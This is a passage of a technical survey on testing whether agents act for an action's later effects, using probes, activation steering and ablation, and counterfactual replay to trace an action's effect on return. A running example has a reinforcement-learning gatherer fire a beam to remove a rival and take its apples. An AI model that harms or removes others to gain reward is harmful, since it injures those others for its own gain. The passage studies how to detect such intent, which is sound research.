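### Steering and ablation

To test whether a network uses what a probe has found, a researcher can push the activations along the probe's direction and let the network carry on from there:

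h′ = h + αw

In this method, called activation steering, α sets the strength of the push. If *w* decodes the value of turning left and the network uses that value to choose, a positive push should make it turn left more often. Ablation instead removes the component of *h* along *w*, so later layers can't use it. If *w* has length 1, this means subtracting (w·h)w from *h*.

*Amnesic Probing* tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it and measuring the effect on the model's main task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model needed it. Removing anything from a network may do damage, so targeted deletions have to be compared with random ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with one widely used deletion method, random deletions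 hurt the main task more than targeted ones in two cases out of three. Two more precise methods passed this check.

An intervention that fails to change the action is harder to interpret. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a robot policy that takes images and a written instruction. A linear probe on its first layer explained 95% of the variation in how much of a task remained. But when the researchers changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction, the probe's output hardly changed, so it was probably tracking the images rather than the task. They then retrained a probe on the tenth layer, with examples of swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction but explained only 33% of the variation.

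They then pushed the first layer's activations as if the robot were a fifth of the task further along. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those it would need later in the task. The researchers conclude that progress cannot steer the policy. I would limit that conclusion to the direction they pushed, because it came from a first-layer probe, the kind that had not responded to the instruction. They did not report pushing along the tenth-layer direction, which had responded to it.

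Results differed for another robot model, OpenVLA-OFT. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports directions that steer it on each of seven physical quantities. The method finds these directions by adjusting the probe's direction to account for how the action-producing part of the network responds to changes. So when steering has no effect, the direction used may have been wrong.

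To show convincingly that an agent's representation of a later effect drives an unrewarded action, a researcher first needs a probe that decodes the effect better than the baselines do. Editing that representation must then change the action in the way the researcher predicted, and edits of the same size in other directions must not have the same result.

### Action values in language-model agents

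In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to action values in three language models: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up useless keys. The researchers did not train the models further.

In their first task, Grid, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. Only the move that reaches the goal achieves anything by itself. The models often walked back and forth, and the 7B model reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps left to the goal after it. They counted steps along the shortest route on the map as the model knew it, treating unseen cells as free, so the value used only information the model had been given.

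The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The model searches and clicks, and at the end gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the instruction. Nobody can calculate the value of a click exactly, so the researchers estimated Q for the model's own policy by having the model continue 40 times after each candidate click and averaging the final rewards.

The probes used activations from before the model had written anything. In Grid, a probe predicted the values of all four moves. In WebShop, a probe used the difference between the activations for two products to predict which was worth more. The table gives the share of decisions in each category.

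| Task and model | Probe and model right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

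In WebShop, the models preferred the better product about half the time, little better than chance, while the probe identified it in 80–84% of cases. Luo and colleagues call this gap value–policy dissociation.

The activations clearly contain enough information for a better choice, but it is less clear that the models had already ranked the actions. Another probe recovered all 25 cells of the Grid map in 72–80% of cases, so the value probe may have worked out part of the ranking from the map. Where an obstacle forced a detour, the Grid value probe did better than a rule that ignores obstacles, so it was not just following that rule. Comparing it with a probe on the raw prompt, or on an untrained network, would exclude more shortcuts. In WebShop, the researchers compared the probe with a rule that matches words in the product to words in the instruction, and that rule already performed well.

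### Pushing along a different direction

When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction by the amount the probe implied, the models' preferences barely changed. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern. The researchers then tried another direction, which they call Natural Value Transport.

An edit along a probe's direction can leave the policy unchanged even when the policy responds to value. Suppose one activation, A, equals value plus a background signal, and another, B, equals the background signal alone. The best probe for value computes A − B, which cancels the background. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds ½ to A and subtracts ½ from B. If the policy depends on A + B, this edit has no effect on it. When value really rises by 1, A rises by 1 and B doesn't change, so an edit that copies this change raises A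 + B and affects the policy.

To find the natural change in Grid, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair they recorded the change in decoded values, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ BΔv

A WebShop experiment compared two products on the same page. To favour an action, it added the change in activations that matched a chosen change in value. In the later layers, this edit shifted all three models towards the action the probe favoured. Random edits of the same size did not do so consistently, and neither did edits from a version with scrambled training pairs or coordinates.

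The probe and the edits also guided the models through whole tasks. Success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the 7B model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the 32B model, on 100 maps each. The 32B model's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The Grid controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the Grid gain.

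These edits meet the third condition better than the second. Marking a cell as blocked changes the network's representation of both obstacles and value, so an edit that copies the whole change alters both. A useful control would copy the change from prompts where a new obstacle leaves every value the same. The experiment also tests the effect of amplifying the signal, but without amplification the models often acted against it. A high decoded value for an action is therefore weak evidence that the model took the action because of that value.

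### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked in a smaller part of the network for value, meaning the chance that a model's answer to a problem will be correct. They trained a small two-layer probe by temporal-difference learning, the method used to train a critic, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and the researchers call these remaining inputs value neurons.

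Before the model starts its answer, these neurons predict success only moderately well. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, they rank the two correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the neurons did on both sets of problems.

The ablation had a much larger effect. The researchers set 1% of the neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The model normally solves 75.2% of them.

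| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy, averaged over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in the second layer also cut accuracy on two other sets of reasoning problems, by 40 and 16 percentage points. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues treat these results as preliminary. They note that the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, and zeroing such neurons could harm a model regardless of what they encode. The factual tests don't rule this out, since general damage would build up more over a long calculation than over a short answer.

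The experiment lacks a prediction about a particular step. If the model uses these neurons to judge its progress, lowering their activity after a promising line of reasoning should make it drop that line and try another. A fall in accuracy is consistent with this explanation, but also with many others.

The researchers also found neurons that track the temporal-difference error, the change in expected success from one paragraph to the next. When a search program generated four candidate paragraphs at a time and used these neurons' activity to choose which one to keep, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. This result doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal, because the search program made the choice.

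### Planned routes in Sokoban

The evidence is stronger for plans than for values, and the best of it comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. An agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. It can't pull them, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. Every step incurs the same small penalty, so until a box reaches a target, every push earns the same reward. The reason for a particular push must therefore be where the box goes later.

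In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of its environment. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and updates it three times before each move.

The researchers used linear probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Probes that read the 32 numbers at that square predicted this far better than similar probes that read the board itself. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network were still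 working on its plan.

They tested plan edits on levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. At each step, they added the probe's direction for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and the direction for a push onto the long route at its start. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56%, 73% or 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to the agent's own walking route worked in 90–99% of cases, compared with roughly 30% for random edits.

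The evidence therefore includes all three parts: a decoded effect, an edit to it, and the predicted change in pushes that earn no reward. But the baseline of around 30% means that merely disturbing the network often sends the agent down the other path.

The probes were trained on what the agent went on to do, so they decode its future behaviour, including where the boxes will go. This does not establish that the agent also compares routes by their consequences. Bush and colleagues support that further claim with examples in which the decoded plan first follows a blocked route and then changes.

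### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of a similar network to see how it arrives at a plan. No probe was necessary, because individual channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, already represented directions. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

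The network builds a route in stages:

- Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on the squares beside them.
- Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
- Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

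The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing the same number of plan channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels to force a different move worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe's direction. For the channels that track the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probe edits did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

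This link between an unrewarded push and its later effect is about as direct as any in these studies. A push gets its strength from a chain of squares that leads to a target, and an obstacle along the chain removes that strength. This is why Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the channels to action values.

The comparison fails for route length. Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so a shorter route has a higher return, but the numbers in the channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because they join up sooner and then suppress competing routes. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Training selected a preference for short routes because they save steps, but the network seems to represent where the boxes have to go without computing how many steps a route would save.

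### Looking for subgoals

The Sokoban result doesn't hold for every agent. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, an extended version of Crafter, and probed its activations for instrumental goals, such as the next item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

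Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows or making torches, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform the new task as well as the retrained copy. The researcher interprets this as evidence that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals and no general planner that one could redirect to a new goal. Training could still have selected a reflex to gather wood because wood is useful.

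Probes for an agent's future position raise a similar problem. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a foraging agent's position some steps ahead from its memory. Because an agent rarely gets far in a few steps, they compared the errors with its average displacement. In some experiments they had also trained the network to report its own position, so finding that information in its memory is poor evidence that it developed a plan unprompted.

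Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues had more success with subgoals in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The data included neither goals nor rewards. In a grid world, linear probes could still decode which location the expert was heading for, and their confidence rose as the expert's moves gave more evidence.

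The researchers then trained a controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that alters the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + Uh

Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences than it had been trained on, in new orders. Control worked best near the middle of the network, while probes could read the subgoal from the middle through the last layer. A layer where information is easy to read is therefore not always a good place to change behaviour.

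This meets the first and third conditions, but the edit is not quite the right one. The researchers trained the controllers to produce the behaviour, so the controllers' success shows that activations in the middle layers can set off a journey of many steps, but not that the subgoal the probe read normally does so. Pushing the activations along the probe's own direction would test whether it does.

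### A plan can include effects that are not its purpose

Only the two Sokoban studies supply all three parts without a serious gap, and even meeting that standard would not show that an agent valued a harmful effect. Suppose an agent breaks a vase only as a side effect, because the vase stands on the box's route to the target. The decoded plan would include a push through the vase's square, and editing the plan would change the agent's pushes as predicted and spare the vase. To test whether the agent valued breaking the vase, the experimenter could remove it and see whether the agent still chose the same route.

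For the gatherers, a researcher would need to edit the forecast of the effect without editing the plan to fire. If the edit makes the network represent the rival as about to leave anyway, an agent that fires to remove the rival should fire less. If it fires more, the probe has probably found the decision to fire and not a forecast that guides it. A second edit could make apples look plentiful, to test whether the agent removes its rival only to get more apples.

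Both edits require a probe that can distinguish "the rival will be gone" from "I am about to fire". The two nearly always occur together in ordinary play, so the researcher would have to fit the probe on episodes where rivals also leave for other reasons and some shots fail.

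## Tracing an action's effect on return through the world

Probes and edits can show that a network forecasts its rival's absence and acts on the forecast, but not whether the agent got any apples because of that absence. To find out, a researcher has to work out how the same episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently, then trace how the difference affected the reward.

### Replaying an episode with one action changed

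The advantage of an action averages over every future that might follow it, so it is a poor guide to any one episode. Suppose a gatherer fires its beam and then collects unusually many apples. Some of them may be due to the shot and some to a lucky crop. If the researcher restarts the game just before the shot and makes the gatherer pick apples instead, the crop will also be different, so the comparison mixes the effect of the shot with a change of luck.

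A structural causal model, the kind of model behind Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, keeps the two apart by treating luck as a set of random inputs. Here the agents' actions have equations and random inputs too, so the inputs determine the whole episode. The standard procedure for asking "what if", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer which random inputs could have produced the recorded episode. Many sets usually could, so the researcher draws a sample of them.
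2. Action: replace the action in question with an alternative.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the inferred random inputs, letting the states and the agents respond to the change.

The average replayed return minus the recorded return is the total counterfactual effect of the change.

The first step is easy in a simulator that stores its random draws, as long as each draw is tied to a particular event, such as the growth of one apple at one step. If a program takes all its random numbers from a single sequence, and the changed action uses one more or one fewer number, the later numbers will go to different events. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls counterfactual simulation a natural check on claims about which action earned a reward, but notes that researchers seldom use it.

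### Why the answer depends on assumptions about noise

Outside a simulator, nobody observes the random inputs, and the recorded frequencies don't determine how those inputs affect the outcome. Suppose a gatherer gets 0 or 1 apple with equal chance when its rival is present, and 1 or 2 with equal chance when the rival is gone. If the gatherer gets 1 apple in an episode with the rival present, these frequencies don't show whether it would have got 1 or 2 in that episode with the rival gone.

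| Assumption about the noise | Apples it would have got alone | Gain in this episode |
|---|---|---|
| Noise monotonicity | 2 for certain | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 1 with probability 2/3, 2 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fresh draw whenever the situation changes | 1 or 2 with equal probability | 1/2 |

Noise monotonicity assumes that the outcomes are ordered and that a higher random number never leads to a lower outcome. Getting 1 apple with the rival present means the number was in the upper half, which gives 2 apples when the rival is gone.

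A Gumbel-max model scores each possible outcome by adding a random amount, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest score occurs. In the replay, the random amounts stay the same and only the probabilities change. One apple has a probability of one half in both situations, so its winning score stays the same, and the score for two apples exceeds it only a third of the time.

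*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the third assumption. Its replay reuses the recorded outcome wherever the state and action match the record, and samples a new one otherwise.

All three models reproduce the same frequencies, so no amount of data from the game can distinguish them. They also all predict that the rival's absence gains one apple on average over many episodes. They differ on its effect in a single episode, which is usually what an investigation of a particular incident needs to establish.

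Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, prove that noise monotonicity with a known order guarantees a unique answer to counterfactual questions of this kind. Every multi-agent game of the usual type has a version that satisfies this assumption, so it doesn't restrict which games one can model. Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max approach (2019) relies instead on counterfactual stability, which means roughly that an outcome can replace the recorded one only if the change raised its probability relative to that of the recorded one. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that this property alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

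They also measured how much a wrong order matters, using a game whose true model they knew, in which six agents move through a graph. Some wrong orders caused large errors. Reversing the right order caused little error, which makes sense because the reversal pairs up the same outcomes. "Up, down, straight" is an arbitrary order, and so is any order of medical treatments, so a careful analyst would try several and check whether the conclusion holds.

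### Following the effect along one route

An action can affect return by several routes. To isolate one, a researcher lets a change in the action travel along chosen arrows in the causal diagram and blocks it on the others. A variable at the end of a blocked arrow responds as if the action had not changed. The resulting change in return is a path-specific effect, such as the 11.0 discounted apples that a shot gains through the rival's 25-step removal.

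An action's effects through other agents are harder to isolate, because agents keep responding to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician accepts or overrides each recommendation. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if it had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending it might have led the clinician to make better decisions afterwards.

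Path-specific effects can be misleading here in two ways. If the researcher blocks the arrow from the recommendation to the patient's next state, the effect through a clinician who looks only at the patient is always zero, even though E could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If the researcher leaves that arrow open, the effect "through the clinician" can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything, because E also changes the patient directly.

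An agent-specific effect avoids both problems by combining two versions of the episode into a third. In the first, the recorded episode, the AI recommends C. In the second, it recommends E and everyone responds naturally. In the third, the AI repeats its recorded actions, starting with C, while the clinician takes the actions from the second version. The third version's outcome minus the recorded outcome is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

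In simulated episodes where treatment failed, the researchers found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The effect through the clinician shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and reached zero for a clinician who always accepted its advice. The path-specific measure was still positive for such a clinician. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Many recommendations that would have saved the patient would therefore have done so largely by changing what the clinician did later.

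### Splitting the whole effect in two

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, then divided the total effect into a part that flows through all later actions and a part that flows through the state of the environment. Let Y(a, b) be the return when the first action is *a* and every later action is the one that would have followed *b*. For firing instead of gathering, the definitions are:

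Total effect = Y(fire, fire) − Y(gather, gather)

Through later actions = Y(gather, fire) − Y(gather, gather)

Through the state = Y(fire, fire) − Y(gather, fire)

The two parts always add up to the total, because Y(gather, fire) cancels.

In the two-gatherer example, suppose the rival not only disappears for 25 steps but also keeps away from the patch for 10 steps after it returns. The shooter now gathers alone for 35 steps. Firing is worth 64.2 and gathering 50, so the total effect is 14.2 discounted apples. About 10.5 of these come from the removal, after subtracting the half apple that the shot costs. The other 3.7 come from the rival's changed behaviour, since

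½ × (γ²⁶ + γ²⁷ + … + γ³⁵) ≈ 3.7

The formula gives this split only if the researcher records the removal as part of the state. To calculate Y(gather, fire), the researcher has to leave the rival on the patch and make it act as it would have acted after being shot. But the rival is removed for 25 steps after a shot, so it can't act during them. The researcher can either assume that its program keeps choosing to gather and that the choice has no effect, or record its action on each of those steps as "none".

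| Record of the removed rival's actions | Y(gather, fire) | Through later actions | Through the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, with no effect while it is absent | 53.7 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| None | 64.7 | 14.7 | −0.5 |

With "none" recorded, the rival in the mixed episode stands idle on the patch for 25 steps and leaves every apple to the shooter. The calculation then attributes the removal to the rival's own actions, and the state route includes only the half apple lost by firing. Both versions are arithmetically correct, but the "gather" record suits the question of what the beam achieved, because the beam kept the rival off the patch, not the rival's policy.

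The "none" record also shows why the state part has to start from Y(fire, fire). Measuring it instead as Y(fire, gather) − Y(gather, gather), which changes the first action and holds all later actions at their recorded values, gives 10.5. Adding this to the 14.7 through later actions gives 25.2, far more than the true total of 14.2, because the sum counts the removal twice.

This issue arises in practice, since Triantafyllou and colleagues' own logs record a "NULL" action for an agent that has finished its task. It also arises in training. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a training method that calculates each agent's baseline from only the agents present at that step, so it needs no placeholder for the missing ones.

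### What the split found in two simulations

In the sepsis simulation, one treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on a ventilator. Replaying the treatment with vasopressors instead, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, gave an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 passed through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 through the patient's condition.

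To divide the part of the effect that passes through agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It adds the participants one at a time in every possible order and gives each the average change that its arrival makes. The shares always add up to the joint effect. Measuring each agent's effect separately doesn't work because the results may not add up this way. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

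The other simulation is a grid where two robots deliver coloured objects and a language model tells them what to do. In the recorded episode, both robots delivered pink objects, for a total reward of 183.2. When the researchers changed only the second robot's pickup, from a pink object to a green one, the language model sent that robot to the green delivery point. In one replay, the total reward rose to 199.0 because the lower penalties on the new route outweighed the green object's lower value.

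The Shapley rule assigned the second robot all of the effect that passed through agents and gave the language model none, because the language model can't move anything itself. But the robot took the green route only after the language model told it to, so a zero share doesn't mean an agent's response was irrelevant. When the researchers changed the language model's instruction instead of the robot's pickup, the total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through later actions and none through the state.

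The method can also divide the state part among later moments, according to how much of the uncertainty about the effect each one resolves. In the sepsis case, it assigned nearly all of the state part to the patient's condition at step 13. This division shows when chance determined the outcome, which may not be when the action had its influence. In the two-gatherer example nothing is random, so the method would give every later state a score of zero.

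### Credit during training

Learning algorithms have a similar problem, credit assignment, which is to decide how much each earlier action contributed to a reward. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, look back from an outcome and estimate how likely it is that each action led to it. If *h* is the probability that the agent took action *a*, given the state it later reached, and π is the probability that its policy gives *a* beforehand, the credit for a later reward is the reward multiplied by

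h / π − 1

An action that becomes no more likely in hindsight gets no credit.

The formula can assign credit wrongly when later states contain traces of the action. Suppose a gatherer fires half the time and each shot leaves a lasting burn on the ground. Forty steps later the rival is back, and the gatherer has a 50% chance of getting an apple whether or not it fired. A state with a burn can only follow a shot, so *h* is 1, π is 0.5, and the shot gets full credit for an apple it didn't help produce. Episodes without a burn give the opposite error. The errors cancel over many episodes, but in any single episode the credit is mostly noise.

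Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues introduced in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, assigns credit by estimating whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had taken another action. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that COCOA works back from a representation of the rewarding event instead of the whole state, which reduces such spurious credit. In the example, an apple at step 40 is equally likely with and without a shot, so *h* is 0.5 and the credit is zero. While the rival is gone, the gatherer always gets an apple after a shot, but only half the time otherwise. Two thirds of the apples at such a step therefore follow a shot, and the shot's credit for each is (2/3)/0.5 − 1, or one third of an apple.

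*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses information from later in the episode, to subtract from the return the effects of luck unrelated to the action.

Li and colleagues' method replays an episode in a structural causal model, which they point out none of these other methods does. It then divides the total effect among the agent's actions by the Shapley rule. Dividing the effect this way matters when any one of several actions would have been enough. If a gatherer fires twice in quick succession and either shot would have removed the rival, leaving out one shot changes nothing, so a replay that leaves out a single action gives neither shot credit for the removal. The Shapley rule gives each shot half of the 11.0 apples.

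In a small maze used to illustrate the method, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. Picking up the key earns no direct reward, but it received about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

The credit the other steps received depended on what the researchers substituted for the agent's actions. When they substituted random moves, every step received similar credit, because one wrong move anywhere can spoil the route. When they instead substituted the moves of a simple navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. The key pickup, the unlocking and the moves in the first room shared the total equally. Even a correctly calculated contribution therefore depends on the alternative used for comparison, as intention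 does in Ward and colleagues' definition.

Rerunning a language-model agent's environment may be slow or impossible, so some methods ask a language model to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method that replaces a turn in the transcript with a default turn and has a model estimate the reward that would have followed. The survey warns that the result is relative to that model unless researchers check it against real reruns. Changing the default turn also changes what the method measures.

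### Credit in teams

When a team shares one reward, an agent can get credit for something its teammates did. An early remedy, difference rewards, pays each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) does something similar for single actions. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a central critic estimates the value of everyone's actions together. COMA then subtracts the average value over the actions that one agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions fixed:

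credit = Q(s, a, others) − Σ π(a′) Q(s, a′, others)

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA and reports that it learned faster and performed better than other multi-agent actor–critic methods at controlling groups of units in StarCraft.

COMA fixes the other agents' actions only for the current step. Its Q values include the effects of whatever the others do later, so its credit combines all the routes into one total. That total also depends on whose reward the critic estimates. The two gatherers collect one apple per step between them whether or not both are present. If they shared one reward, the shot that gains the shooter 10.5 apples would reduce the team's return by half an apple, and COMA would make the shot less likely.

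*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies an older idea, removing an agent to measure its effect, to a pair of language models. One model, the Thinker, helps another, the Solver. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone. This can show that the Thinker's text helped, but not which part helped or how.

### Asking a simulator

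*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXIS, a tool that lets a language model run counterfactual experiments in a simulator. When a user asks why an agent did something, the language model queries the simulator, reads the results and drafts an explanation, for up to ten rounds. The "whatif" query forces an agent to take a different action from a chosen moment, and "remove" deletes an agent from the start. Another query adds an agent, and a fourth looks up what an agent was doing.

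In one driving scenario, a user asked why vehicle 0 had moved to the left lane. When the simulator kept vehicle 0 in its lane, vehicle 0 had to slow down because vehicle 1 was merging in front of it. When the simulator stopped vehicle 1 from merging, or removed it, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. The first result shows that the lane change let vehicle 0 avoid slowing down. The other two come much closer to testing why it changed lanes, because they show what it did when it had nothing to avoid. For the gatherers, "whatif" could replace the shot with gathering, and "remove" could take away the rival to test whether the shooter still fires.

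Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated how correct each explanation was, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The table compares explanations written with AXIS to those written without the simulator.

| Model | Correctness, out of 5 | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
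|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Correctness rose for all five models, but the standard errors are around 0.3, so the gain for any one model could be chance. The comparison also favours AXIS because the researchers reported its best round for each question, chosen partly by its correctness score. They plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

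AXIS needs only a simulator that can override an agent's actions and continue from there. It doesn't require the simulator to repeat the same random events, so in a game with a lot of chance, the outcome of a single "whatif" query could differ because of luck rather than the changed action. Repeating each query many times would help estimate the action's average effect.

### Scoring influence without a reward

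*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes Intended Cooperation Values for cases where an observer has the agents' policies but no reward signal or value function. The method applies the agents' moves one at a time, in random order. After each move, it checks how the agents that have yet to move would now choose, and credits the mover if they have become more certain what to do. It measures certainty as the largest possible entropy of the choice minus its actual entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. If a teammate was equally likely to go in either of two directions and is now certain to take one, the mover gets one bit of credit. A second score measures whether agents would act alike in each other's positions.

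In the motivating example, two players must both reach a star, and one can open a shortcut for the other by stepping on a key. This makes the other player more certain to take the shortcut. Selmonaj and colleagues argue that the first player deserves credit for its intention even if the other happens to go a different way in that round.

The scores were compared with trained value functions in three games. In a foraging game, where agents must surround an apple together, certainty and value generally rose together. In a game of tag, the prey's value fell as predators approached, but it became more certain what to do, presumably because it had to flee. In simulated football, the other players had almost no average effect on the certainty of the player with the ball. Greater certainty can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in value, and telling which requires knowledge of the game.

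The score depends on how a move changes the other agents' choices, so a player that steps on the key by accident gets the same credit as one that meant to help. The word "intended" is therefore too strong. The method would also work poorly for the beam, because a rival that has left the game has no choice to become certain about.

### Effects that were not the reason

All these methods measure what an action did or was likely to do, but an effect that raised the return may not be the reason the agent acted. The rival's 10 steps of keeping away are worth 3.7 apples to the shooter, but a shooter that has only met fearless rivals could not have expected them. Triantafyllou and colleagues similarly argue that, in the sepsis case, a clinician who has never worked with the current version of the AI can't be expected to predict its responses. They would therefore leave out the part of the effect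 that passed through the AI and assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

Conversely, an agent may act for an effect that never occurs. If the beam misses, the shot contributes −0.5 apples, but the shooter may still have fired to remove its rival. An analysis of that episode alone would find no benefit to explain the shot.

Contributions are better evidence about why training favoured an action, provided they come from the training episodes. If rivals began to keep away only after the shooter was firing regularly, the 3.7 apples can't explain how the shooting started, although they may have helped to maintain it. Even then, an actor–critic agent learns from its critic's estimates, which may overstate or understate the shot's contribution.

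To test whether a trained shooter fires to scare its rival away, an experimenter could change the beam so that it removes nobody but still scares the rival away for 10 steps. Firing would then earn 4.2 more apples than gathering. Given information about the change, a shooter that fires only to remove its rival should stop, while one that fires to scare it away should continue. A shooter that fires from habit would also continue. To tell these last two apart, the experimenter needs a second version in which the harmless beam no longer scares the rival.

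## Removing competitors in multi-agent games

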